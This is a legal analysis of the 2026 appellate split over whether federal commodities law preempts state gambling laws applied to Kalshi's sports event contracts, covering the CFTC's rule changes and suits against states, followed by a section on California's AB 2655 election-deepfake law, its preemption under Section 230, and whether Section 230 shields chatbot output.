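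The parties then disagreed about which field federal law might occupy. New Jersey described the field as sports gambling, which Congress has never taken over. Porter defined it as trading on designated contract markets. He argued that this definition was narrower and came from the statute's text, and that under precedent, courts should avoid defining a preempted field too broadly. Earlier decisions in three other circuits had held that the CEA displaces state regulation of futures trading. Under Porter's definition, New Jersey's attempt to ban particular contracts on Kalshi's exchange fell within the field.

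The savings clauses did not change his conclusion. The clause for state regulators is subject to the provisions before it, including the grant of jurisdiction over swaps. He read the clause for courts as preserving common-law claims, such as fraud or negligence, which do not let a state decide what an exchange may list.

Porter also found obstacle preemption, a form of conflict preemption. He reasoned that Congress wanted one set of rules for futures trading, and that letting each state enforce its own gambling laws would restore the patchwork Congress had abolished. Because that was enough, he did not decide whether Kalshi could comply with both New Jersey law and CFTC rules.

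The opinion is weakest on § 40.11. Porter wrote that the CFTC had not yet acted to prohibit sports contracts and had chosen not to enforce its regulation against them. But the regulation applies directly to exchanges, and an agency doesn't repeal a ban by failing to enforce it. His defense of his broad definition of "swap" is also weak. New Jersey warned that the definition would turn bingo and ping-pong matches into swaps. Porter called such cases far-fetched and noted that the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission can narrow the definition by rule.

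### Judge Roth's dissent

Judge Jane Roth began with Kalshi's page for a January 2026 football game between the Carolina Panthers and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers, which offered markets on the winner, the point spread, the total points and whether a named receiver would score. She called these "virtually indistinguishable" from what DraftKings and FanDuel sell, and she quoted Kalshi's own marketing, which called them sports betting. In her view, a federal license and a different name could not turn gambling into futures trading.

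She did not decide whether the contracts are swaps. She conceded that they fit the definition comfortably on a plain reading, but so would a charity raffle or a bet between neighbors on a ping-pong match, since one of the neighbors stands to gain money. Under that reading, Section 2(e) would make anyone who gambled off an exchange a felon, and she doubted that Congress could have intended that.

Roth's main disagreement concerned the presumption against preemption. States have policed gambling throughout the country's history, and Congress declared in 1978 that they should have the "primary responsibility" for deciding which forms are legal within their borders. Federal gambling statutes mostly fill gaps in state law and expressly leave room for it. Porter had replied that states traditionally regulate gambling within their borders and not across them. Roth answered that New Jersey claimed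 authority only over bets inside New Jersey. She therefore concluded that a close case should go to the state, and she found no "clear and manifest purpose" to displace state authority.

Roth agreed that federal law occupies the regulation of trading on licensed exchanges, but she thought that subject was too narrow for field preemption. Courts usually find field preemption in broad subjects with a dominant federal interest, such as immigration and foreign affairs, and she called exchange trading a mere subfield of futures trading. In her view, federal control of that subfield could not displace state authority over gambling, a subject in which the CFTC has no expertise. She added that the savings clauses, whatever their limits, show that Congress left some room for state law and so did not fully occupy the field.

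She also rejected both kinds of conflict preemption. Kalshi claimed it could not obey New Jersey law without breaking a CFTC rule that exchanges must give customers "impartial access". Roth read that rule as a ban on discriminatory membership terms, such as limiting access to the rich. On her reading, it does not require an exchange to offer every contract in every state. New Jersey's lawyer had also named a company, Sporttrade, that offers event contracts there while complying with state and federal rules.

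On obstacle preemption, Roth accepted that Congress valued uniformity, but not at any cost. She thought the special rule and § 40.11 were better evidence of what Congress wanted. If federal regulations already ban gaming contracts, she reasoned, a state that bans them furthers federal policy, and the CFTC's failure to enforce its own rule cannot preempt state law. She quoted Senator Blanche Lincoln, who told the Senate in 2010 that the CFTC should stop contracts built around events like the Super Bowl because people would use them solely for gambling. Lincoln, who had left the Senate years earlier, had joined a brief supporting Kalshi. Roth thought gaming was at most a peripheral concern of Dodd-Frank, and that because section 16(e) does not mention exchanges, the presumption against preemption should decide the question in the state's favor.

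Her concession that federal law occupies exchange trading weakens her position, because New Jersey was trying to control which contracts an exchange could list. The point about § 40.11 is much harder to answer, but it works only against conflict preemption. If Congress has occupied the field, *Arizona* bars even state rules that support the federal ones, and it would be up to the CFTC to punish Kalshi's breach of a federal regulation.

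### The Ninth Circuit: a sports bet is not a swap

In Nevada's case, the trial judge, Andrew Gordon, granted Kalshi an injunction in April 2025. Crypto.com, another licensed exchange, then asked him for the same protection. He refused because he concluded that its sports contracts were not swaps, and he later dissolved Kalshi's injunction too. On August 28, 2026, a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel upheld that decision for sports contracts.

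Nelson held, in Kalshi's favor, that section 2 is an express preemption provision. He reasoned that "exclusive" jurisdiction excludes everyone else, including states, and that if the grant had no effect on states, the words "Except as hereinabove provided" in the savings clause would serve no purpose. Congress used plainer words in section 16(e), but Nelson did not require specific wording. He also declined to apply the presumption against preemption, relying on the Supreme Court's *Franklin* decision about express clauses, though he remarked that the presumption would have made the case much easier.

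However, the provision covers only the transactions it specifies. Nelson gave the example of spot contracts, which are sales for immediate delivery. Exchanges can list them, but they lie outside the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. State law can therefore still apply to some trading on a licensed exchange, and the outcome depended on whether a sports contract is a swap.

Nelson decided that a sports outcome probably isn't an "event". Dictionaries define an "event" as something that happens, which favors Kalshi, and some define it as an outcome, though they often mark that sense as archaic. In ordinary speech, Nelson thought, nobody calls the Dodgers' winning the World Series an "event". Like the trial judge, he also read the requirement of an economic consequence narrowly. In his reading, the event must be inherently connected with such a consequence, since almost anything eventually affects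 somebody's finances.

The rest of the definition supported the same reading. Its other parts mainly concern financial instruments and measures, and businesses use swaps to reduce risks they already carry, whereas a sports contract creates a risk the customer didn't have. Nelson was also troubled, as Roth had been, that under Kalshi's reading everyone who placed a bet at Caesars would violate section 2(e). Porter had dismissed the ping-pong example as far-fetched, but Kalshi lists table tennis.

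Because Congress has legislated about gambling many times, Nelson found it implausible that it had handed the whole subject to a financial regulator through the definition of "swap" in a bill about Wall Street. That would be "hiding an elephant in a mousehole", in the Supreme Court's phrase. He also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency takes control of a matter of great economic and political importance. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024.

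This part of the opinion is persuasive as a prediction of what Congress had in mind, but less so as a reading of its words. Nelson acknowledged that "event" and "associated with" each allow competing, legitimate interpretations. Weather swaps are the hardest example for him. He said that weather is unlike the winner of a game but gave little explanation. Storms cause losses that farmers and utilities need to insure against, which may be the difference, but a bar owner also loses money when the local team misses the playoffs, so the difference looks like one of degree. Kalshi also had support from the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which excludes trades on licensed exchanges from its definition of a bet. Nelson answered that this definition was never meant to alter other laws.

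He then read "shall not list" in § 40.11 as a ban that binds Kalshi until the CFTC amends the rule. Kalshi and the CFTC argued that sports contracts don't involve gaming. But two years earlier, while defending its election contracts, Kalshi had told a federal appeals court that a contract on a sporting event was the classic example of gaming and that Congress did not want sports betting on derivatives markets.

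The ban applies to contracts based on an excluded commodity, which is in tension with Nelson's conclusion that sports contracts probably aren't based on one because their economic consequences are too remote. But the two points make sense as alternatives. If Kalshi is wrong about the definitions, section 2 does not protect its contracts, and if it is right, federal regulations forbid it to list them. Kalshi could still argue that only the CFTC may punish a forbidden listing. Nelson answered that if Kalshi certified a life insurance policy as an event contract and the CFTC did nothing, nobody would conclude that all fifty states had lost their power to regulate that policy.

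Nelson quickly rejected the remaining theories. Kalshi could obey both laws by geofencing, as Nevada's licensed operators do, and blocking sports contracts for customers located in the state. On field preemption, Nelson agreed with Porter that the CEA leaves states no room to regulate futures trading, and said that a state could not regulate weather or interest-rate swaps. But he followed *Oneok* in asking what the state law targets, and Nevada's law targets gambling.

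Judge Kenneth Lee joined the decision and wrote separately. He agreed that few people would call the New York Mets' latest loss an "event", and that a single game in a 162-game season is hardly associated with an economic consequence, even if fans buy more beer after a loss. He used the major questions doctrine to help choose the probable meaning of vague words from the possible ones. But he hesitated because the special rule lets the CFTC decide whether gaming contracts are contrary to the public interest, which suggests that Congress did not bar all of them, and because some unusual sports events could perhaps support a valid swap. He left the question open because § 40.11 currently bars gaming contracts and, in his view, controlled the appeal.

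### The Sixth Circuit: no preemption even if it is a swap

Two trial judges within the Sixth Circuit had disagreed. In Tennessee, Judge Aleta Trauger found that sports contracts were swaps and blocked the state from enforcing its law. In the Southern District of Ohio, Chief Judge Sarah Morrison refused to do the same in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Schuler*. Morrison wrote that the CEA has some preemptive effect, but that its first savings clause leaves states ample room to regulate matters tangential to trading in swaps and futures. She added that section 16(e) expressly preempts gambling laws in limited circumstances.

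In April 2026 the appeals court refused to protect Kalshi while the appeal continued, and called the preemption arguments "largely in equipoise (if not favoring Ohio)", as Law360 reported in *Where the Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (2026). At the hearing, Ohio's solicitor general, Mathura Sridharan, argued that the CFTC's jurisdiction is exclusive only among federal regulators. "Exclusive jurisdiction", she said, was "a really weird way to say preemption" for a Congress that wrote "supersede and preempt" elsewhere in the same statute. The best reply is Nelson's argument about the savings clause. The clause names both state and federal regulators and subordinates them to the grant of exclusive jurisdiction, which would be odd if the grant concerned only federal agencies.

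On September 25, 2026, the Sixth Circuit decided both cases for the states in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), by a 3–0 vote (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). Judge Julia Smith Gibbons wrote that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts meet the definition of a swap, agreeing with the Ninth Circuit. As an independent second holding, she wrote that even if the contracts are swaps, the CEA neither expressly nor impliedly preempts Ohio's or Tennessee's gambling laws. The court upheld Morrison's refusal, vacated Trauger's injunction and sent the cases back.

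That second holding is the bigger setback for Kalshi. In the Ninth Circuit, an exchange that persuaded judges to accept a wider definition of "swap" could then rely on express preemption, but in the Sixth it would still lose. Kalshi asked the full Sixth Circuit in October to rehear the case, arguing that the CFTC's recent rule proposals "substantially undermine" the decision, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*.

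### The Fourth Circuit follows, without a common reason

The Maryland case, *KalshiEX v. Martin*, had been pending since August 2025, when a trial judge refused Kalshi an injunction. The judge thought the savings clause "cuts both ways", according to a brief in the Ohio case that quotes him. Because of the presumption against preemption, he resolved the ambiguity in the state's favor.

On November 17, 2026, the Fourth Circuit upheld that refusal by two votes to one (Raymond, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, 2026). The two judges in the majority reached the result for different reasons (Tupikova, *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*, 2026). Maryland can keep enforcing its licensing law, but later courts may find little shared reasoning to follow. Kalshi responded to the split by saying the ruling "demonstrates there is no unified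 coherent legal argument against prediction markets." That is a fair point about the reasoning, but it helps Kalshi less because the company has lost in three of four circuits.

### Where the courts part

| Court | Is a sports contract a swap? | Can state gambling law reach a swap on a licensed exchange? | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, April 6, 2–1 | Yes | No: field and conflict preemption | Kalshi |
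| Ninth Circuit, August 28, 3–0 | Probably not | No: section 2 expressly preempts state regulation of such swaps | Nevada, on sports contracts |
| Sixth Circuit, September 25, 3–0 | Kalshi has not shown that it is | Yes, for the Ohio and Tennessee laws | Ohio and Tennessee |
| Fourth Circuit, November 17, 2–1 | No common ground in the majority | No common ground in the majority | Maryland |

The Third and Ninth Circuits would both probably stop a state from banning a contract on whether a hurricane will reach Florida in September. The Sixth Circuit's second holding concerned sports contracts, but its reasoning might also let a state treat the hurricane contract as a wager.

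Suppose a casino obtained a CFTC license and listed each spin of its roulette wheel as an event contract. In the Ninth Circuit, the spin would not be a swap, so state law would apply. The Sixth Circuit would let state law apply whether or not the spin was a swap. The Third Circuit would have to decide whether the spin has an economic consequence. If it did, the state could not regulate the contract and would have to rely on the CFTC to ban it. The example is far-fetched, as Porter would say, but contracts on a single player's touchdowns would also have seemed far-fetched in 2010.

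A narrowly defined field usually protects the states, as it protected California in the 1983 nuclear case. Porter's narrow field instead favors preemption because it includes any state law that controls what happens on a licensed exchange, whatever the law's purpose. A broader field, all sports gambling, favors the states because Congress plainly hasn't occupied it. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi's Sports Contract Cases Turn on Three Textual Hurdles* describes how the choice of field also affects a court's method. Courts that start from exchange trading tend to treat the case as a question of statutory text, while those that start from gambling bring in the doctrines that protect traditional state powers.

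The Ninth Circuit's test looks to the target of the state law, which avoids drawing a boundary but has its own difficulty. The antitrust suits in *Oneok* did not forbid anyone to sell gas, whereas Nevada's gambling law, applied to Kalshi, forbids the sale of the contract itself, about as direct an effect on trading as a state can have. Nelson's conclusion on fields therefore depends on his conclusion about swaps, as he acknowledged when he explained his disagreement with the Third Circuit. His opinion thus depends almost entirely on the definition of a swap.

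The judges' views on the presumption against preemption did not line up neatly with the outcomes. Roth would have let the presumption decide the case. Porter thought the text overcame it even if states have long regulated gambling, and he cited a 2025 Sixth Circuit decision for the view that interstate gambling is not a traditional state subject. Nelson refused to apply the presumption but reached much the same result by using the history of state gambling regulation to interpret "swap". A state can apparently get the presumption's benefit without the presumption itself, if the federal statute contains a word vague enough for a court to narrow using that history.

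### What a preliminary injunction leaves open

The Third and Ninth Circuits disagreed about the law, since Porter called the statute's text clear and Nelson rejected his reading of it. They also used different tests. All of these rulings concerned preliminary injunctions, and in the Third Circuit Kalshi needed only a "reasonable chance" of winning, meaning one "significantly better than negligible", which may be well below one half. In the Ninth, it had to show that it was likely to succeed. A company with a 40% chance of winning could therefore get an injunction in New Jersey and be denied one in Nevada even if the two courts read the statute the same way.

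The courts also weighed the harm to Kalshi differently. The Third Circuit accepted that Kalshi would lose business and goodwill, and pointed to a trading partner that had refused to list its contracts in New Jersey. Nelson thought that a company of Kalshi's size could afford geofencing, and that it had caused most of the other harm itself by expanding its sports business despite a federal ban.

No court has entered a final judgment on whether sports contracts are swaps. Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court could resolve the split now or wait for a case with a fuller record. The Ninth Circuit sent Kalshi's election contracts back to the trial judge, who had not analyzed them separately. Nevada may have a harder time arguing that those contracts are not swaps, since an election has more obvious economic consequences than a ball game.

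The states' position also rests partly on § 40.11, a regulation that the CFTC can change. If the agency amends it to permit sports contracts, that would remove Roth's best argument against conflict preemption and Lee's reason for leaving the special rule alone. Nevada would then depend on the Ninth Circuit's definition of a swap. Ohio and Tennessee would still have the Sixth Circuit's second holding, which applies even if every sports contract on Kalshi's exchange is a swap.

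## The CFTC's rules and lawsuits against the states

By the time the CFTC amended § 40.11 on December 4, 2026, it had spent most of the year trying to settle the preemption dispute in the exchanges' favor. It sued states that apply gambling law to prediction markets, and it rewrote the regulations that states had used against Kalshi in court. Congress gave the CFTC authority over futures and swaps, so its rules carry more legal weight than an official's statement of policy, though how much more depends on which question a court is deciding.

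### The suits against the states

By late October 2026 the federal government had sued at least ten states over prediction markets, according to ABC News' *Kalshi, founders charged, escalating fight over who can regulate prediction markets* (2026). Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal courts normally refuse to halt a state prosecution at the defendant's request, but several appeals courts do not apply that rule when the United States itself sues. Arizona was the first state to bring criminal charges against Kalshi. A judge put that case on hold, and the federal government won an injunction against the state on May 5, 2026.

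The CFTC sued Minnesota the same month and obtained an injunction about ten weeks later (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Federal government sues Utah, seeks stop to the state's lawsuit against Kalshi*, 2026). Both orders predate the Ninth and Sixth Circuit rulings for the states. Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit, and Daniel Wallach, a gaming lawyer, told the Associated Press that the state could soon regain its power to prosecute.

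By the time the CFTC sued Utah, a federal judge had refused to protect Kalshi there, and two Tenth Circuit judges had declined in September to shield the company during its appeal, according to Law360's *10th Circ. Won't Block Utah Enforcement Amid Kalshi Appeal*. In October Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, sued Kalshi in state court. The CFTC responded with a federal complaint on Monday, October 26, and Brown filed criminal charges that Wednesday, according to the dates in KSL's *Feds sue Utah over attempt to ban Kalshi; AG files criminal charges*. The fourteen charges, thirteen of them felonies, named Kalshi and its two founders. An undercover agent had bet on twelve games while repeatedly confirming that he was in Utah.

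The federal complaint argued that the CEA "expressly and impliedly preempts state gambling law as applied to event contracts." It asked the court to stop Utah's civil suit and bar the state from investigating companies that the CFTC regulates, along with their affiliates and partners. Judge Robert Shelby indicated that the agency's lawyers had a "steep hill to climb," according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026). Kalshi paused its Utah operations on November 23, citing early signals from that case. Utah moved the next day to drop the criminal charges, but in a way that lets it refile them if Kalshi returns. Brown said seven prediction market companies had agreed to leave the state.

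Despite the CFTC's suit, Kalshi closed in Utah within a month. The agency was a stronger plaintiff than the exchanges, but it had to rely on the same statute that two appeals courts had already interpreted against Kalshi.

### Three changes to the regulations

The CFTC has also tried to change the regulations that judges will consult. In 2024 it proposed barring sports and election contracts from exchanges and wrote that "The Commission is not a gaming regulator," which the brief in the *2026 Membership Book* quotes against Kalshi. The CFTC (2026) withdrew that proposal in February under its new chairman, Michael Selig.

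In October the agency issued two rules on the definition of "swap". One, which took effect on October 19, excludes casino games and wagers at licensed sportsbooks (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*). Judge Nelson in the Ninth Circuit and Judge Roth in the Third had objected that Kalshi's reading of the term would mean ordinary casino customers were violating section 2(e). The rule addresses that objection by establishing that those customers' bets are not swaps.

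VitalLaw's *sportsbook wagers are not ‘swaps’ but sports-related event contracts are* (2026) lists the CFTC's five reasons for excluding casino bets from the definition of a swap. Customers accept the house's price and cannot trade their bets, no clearinghouse guarantees payment, states and tribes have long regulated the business, nobody in the derivatives industry calls a casino bet a swap, and there is no indication that Congress meant the definition to include gambling. The last two reasons can also be used against the CFTC, because the states say the same of a contract on a football game. VitalLaw also points out that the rule depends on who supervises the seller and whether an organized exchange offers the transaction, not on the economics of the deal, so a bet on the Raiders is a swap on Kalshi but not at Caesars.

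Nelson could reply that he was asking what Congress meant in 2010, and that a regulation written sixteen years later to avoid an absurd result is poor evidence that Congress chose the wording that produced that result. But the CFTC has a good precedent, because agencies have narrowed the statute's broad definition of a swap from the start. Read literally, that definition also covers ordinary insurance, since a policy pays out on an event with a financial consequence. In 2012 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) excluded insurance by rule, using one test for the product and another for the provider. The October exclusion also has a "Provider Test", which depends on whether a state or tribal gaming authority supervises the seller.

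The other October rule is still a proposal. It would add contracts on sports, politics, culture and weather to the definition of a swap. It is aimed at Nelson's central conclusion in the Ninth Circuit's decision, that the result of a game is probably not an "event" and that its economic consequences are too remote. Selig called these contracts "commodity derivatives squarely within the CFTC's regulatory remit".

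The December rule concerns the sentence in § 40.11 that said exchanges "shall not list" gaming contracts. Nelson had read that sentence as a ban that bound Kalshi until the agency amended it. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the final rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. This test is closer to the CEA's special rule, which also requires the CFTC to make a finding before a ban.

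The CFTC reversed its position on whether sports contracts involve gaming. Its lawyer had told the Ninth Circuit that they do not. The June proposal behind the December rule defined gaming as a rule-governed activity that people engage in for recreation or entertainment, with measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* notes that this definition covers both a football score and a spin of a roulette wheel. Lawyers who spoke to InGame thought the reversal shrewd, since an agency that reviews sports contracts as gaming can say that it is actually regulating them. But once the CFTC agrees that the underlying activity is gaming, it is harder to deny that the states are acting within their traditional authority.

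| CFTC rule | Part of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning at stake | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sportsbook and casino wagers are not swaps | If Kalshi is right, everyone who bets at a casino violates section 2(e) | In force since October 19 |
| Contracts on sports, politics, culture and weather are swaps | A game's result is probably not an "event" with an inherent economic consequence | Proposed |
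| Gaming contracts are barred only after a public-interest finding | § 40.11 already forbids Kalshi to list sports contracts | Final; takes effect 60 days after publication |

### How much an agency's reading counts

Before 2024, the proposed definition might have settled the dispute. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, and Nelson had conceded that the key words in the definition can be read more than one way. *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005) even let an agency adopt a reading that an appeals court had already rejected, as long as the statute was ambiguous.

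The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by fishing companies to a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves the best reading of a statute, and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is unclear. An agency's view can still inform their judgment, especially if the agency formed it when the statute was new and has held it ever since. The CFTC can point to years of overseeing event contracts on other subjects. It has little comparable history to cite on sports, since two years ago it wanted to ban the contracts it now defends.

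Courts give even less weight to an agency's view that federal law preempts state law. The leading case is *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, sued over the warnings on a brand-name antinausea drug after a clinic injected her with it and she lost part of her arm. In 2006, while her case was pending, the FDA declared in the introduction to a new labeling rule that its approval of a label preempted suits like hers. The Court gave that declaration no deference. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that an agency may have special insight into how a state law affects a federal program, and that a court should weigh its explanation by how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is. But the court decides whether the state law is preempted.

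The FDA's declaration did badly on that test. In 2000 the agency told the states that its rule would not preempt their laws, and it later announced the opposite without giving them a chance to comment. The CFTC has been no more consistent than the FDA was, but it has been more careful about procedure. It took comments on the June proposal until July 27, and more than 40 state attorneys general filed objections.

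### The power to "further define" swaps

*Loper Bright* left an exception that the CFTC can use, which applies when Congress expressly gives an agency the power to define a term. A court then decides how far that power extends and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within it, but does not choose the definition itself. The Dodd-Frank Act grants this power by directing the CFTC and the SEC to "further define" "swap". In June 2026 the two agencies asked the public how to do so, in the CFTC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of ‘Swap’ and ‘Security-Based Swap’* (2026).

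This is the CFTC's best legal argument, and it has three weaknesses. The word "further" suggests adding detail to a definition Congress already wrote, for example by setting a dollar threshold for an economic consequence. A rule that called every bet on a licensed exchange a swap would instead replace the definition, and the proposal comes closer to doing that if Nelson is right that the result of a game is not an "event" at all. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), when it held that a power to "modify" requirements did not allow an agency to make fundamental changes to them.

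The major questions doctrine, which Nelson invoked, is another obstacle, because a general power to refine definitions may not be the clear statement the doctrine requires. The grant also names both agencies, so any definition the CFTC adopted without the SEC could be challenged on that ground alone.

Even if the CFTC's new definition fully succeeds, it would settle only what a swap is. Congress did not give the agency similar power to decide whether the CEA displaces state gambling law, and *Wyeth* leaves that question to the courts. The definition's effect would therefore vary by circuit. In the Ninth Circuit, where the outcome depended on the definition, a valid rule that made sports contracts swaps could win the Nevada case for Kalshi. The rule would change little in the Sixth Circuit, because that court's second holding does not depend on the definition.

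### The petitions at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court is considering three petitions that followed the split between the Third and Ninth Circuits. New Jersey, which lost in the Third Circuit, filed one of them, No. 26-299. Garman warns in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that one of the three would not let the justices reach express preemption, which would leave the dispute only partly resolved. The Third Circuit relied on field and conflict preemption, so New Jersey's case raises express preemption less directly than Nevada's does.

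New Jersey has good reason to want a quick answer, since it is under an injunction while Nevada, Ohio, Tennessee and Maryland can enforce their laws. Kalshi wants the Court to wait, and the CFTC's calendar helps explain why. Courts deciding whether to block future enforcement generally apply the regulations in force on the day they rule. The December rule should take effect in early 2027, in time to count even if the justices took a case this winter and decided it by summer. The proposed definition of a swap, the rule Kalshi needs most, is less certain to be ready. If a case arrived a year later, Kalshi could probably argue from a finished regulation, issued under an express grant of power, as well as from the words that Nelson found ambiguous.

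Waiting is also risky for Kalshi. Each new loss makes the Third Circuit look more isolated, and the next commissioners can undo a regulation, just as the current commissioners recently abandoned the 2024 proposal.

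## Election deepfakes: a California law overridden by Section 230

The prediction market cases have so far produced only preliminary rulings, but a California case about AI-generated election content has reached a final judgment. In August 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento ruled that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 preempted the state's law. Section 230 shields websites from liability for what their users post.

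In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted the video on X, and Governor Gavin Newsom said it should be illegal. On September 17 Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2655 and AB 2839. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X Corp., the video site Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also sued.

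### What AB 2655 required

California's AB 2655, the *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024*, applied to websites, apps, search engines and advertising networks with at least a million users in the state. It covered audio and visual media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, including "the output of chatbots".

When a Californian reported a post that falsely showed a candidate saying or doing something, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours if the post was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. This duty ran from 120 days before an election through election day, or until 60 days afterward for fakes of elections officials that could undermine confidence in a result. Earlier in the campaign, and for certain other fakes in election advertising, the platform had to add a label saying the material was manipulated and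 not authentic. Platforms also had to find and remove copies of fakes they had already taken down, offer an easy way to report posts, and answer each report within 36 hours.

Under AB 2655, candidates, officials and prosecutors could ask a court to order a platform to comply, but they could not collect damages, and they needed clear and convincing evidence. Platforms had to remove or label a post only if they knew that it met the law's criteria or recklessly ignored the fact. The law exempted satire and parody. It let people sue a platform for leaving a post up but not for taking one down. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) argues that this would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

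### Why Section 230 overrode it

In 1995 a New York court held that an online service that removed some users' posts was legally responsible for the rest. Congress responded with Section 230, under which no provider or user of an "interactive computer service", a term that covers websites and apps, may be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" source. If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta.

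Section 230 also contains a savings clause, which lets states enforce any law "that is consistent with this section", and an express preemption clause, which forbids any lawsuit or liability under a state or local law "that is inconsistent with this section". A court therefore has to decide only whether the state law is consistent with the protection Congress gave.

Judge John Mendez read his decision from the bench on August 5, 2025, and X Corp.'s brief quotes much of it. He applied a three-part Ninth Circuit test, under which Section 230 protects a defendant if it provides an interactive computer service, the state law treats it as a publisher, and the information came from someone else. Nobody disputed the first and third parts. Mendez found that AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers because deciding whether to withdraw a post is what publishers do. He likened labeling a post to editing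 it, since a label changes how the post appears. He also found the duty to accept reports preempted, because it existed to support the duties to remove and label posts.

Mendez also rejected the reporting duty on the ground that Section 230 protects companies from liability for giving users "the technical means to restrict access" to objectionable material, and he regarded a reporting tool as such a means. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the provision protects a company from liability for an action it took, whereas AB 2655 held companies responsible for failing to act. The weakness may matter little in practice, because a reporting system has almost no use once platforms are free to ignore the reports.

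AB 2655 included a clause meant to preserve whatever parts of the law courts could uphold, but Mendez ruled that "the entire statute is preempted", according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The legislature had notice of this risk because the state Senate's Judiciary Committee had predicted that a preemption challenge under Section 230 was likely.

The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, barred enforcement only against X Corp. and Rumble. Eight days later, in the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California agreed not to enforce the law against any provider that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

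### California's appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. The parties filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, and the court had not ruled by August. The state concedes two parts of the Section 230 test and contests only whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers.

Its main argument is that a publisher exercises discretion, and AB 2655 left platforms none because they had to remove or label whatever met the statutory definition. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's editorial choice. That reply is persuasive, because if Section 230 did not apply to mandatory removals, states could order platforms to remove almost anything. Platforms would also still have had to judge whether a video was satire or likely to harm a candidate. California's lawyers would not say in court whether the Harris parody met the nearly identical definition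 in AB 2839.

The state also argues that AB 2655 did not make platforms monitor their sites, since its duties began with a user's report. But the law did require them to look for copies of material they had removed, and since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have applied Section 230 to hosts that ignored complaints. Finally, California argues that platforms would be liable for breaking a statute, not for publishing. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), however, the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to claims under federal child pornography statutes because the company could have avoided liability only by removing posts. California will probably lose unless the panel distinguishes that decision.

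### The companion law on people who post deepfakes

AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content, and it let anyone who received such content sue for damages. Kohls could post his parody lawfully only with a prescribed disclaimer. Section 230 did not protect him because he had made the video himself, so he relied on the First Amendment.

On August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He found that it discriminated by topic, speaker and viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. Such a law survives only if the state has a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections but thought California could have limited the law to a narrower set of falsehoods, such as lies about when and where to vote, or relied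 on defamation law and fact-checking. He also found the law too vague.

The two rulings leave lawmakers with different options, because Congress can make exceptions to Section 230 but not to the First Amendment. In the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, Congress required platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request. Mendez decided only the preemption question, so AB 2655 may also be vulnerable under the First Amendment. The Babylon Bee, Rumble and Kohls have asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold his judgment on that ground too, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

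### Text that a chatbot writes itself

Section 230 helped X because other people had supplied the posts. It protects a company only from liability for information from "another information content provider", and it defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that builds a chatbot seems at least partly responsible for the sentences it generates.

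Many lawyers think that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the provision as a congressman, agrees, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 Supreme Court argument, as GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* recounts. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, though no court had settled the matter.

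Developers can argue that Section 230 protects them because a chatbot remixes what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* responds that this argument should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. Developers can also point to the statute's definitions, which extend protection to makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Those definitions would cover a chatbot company, but the company would still have to show that the information came from somebody else.

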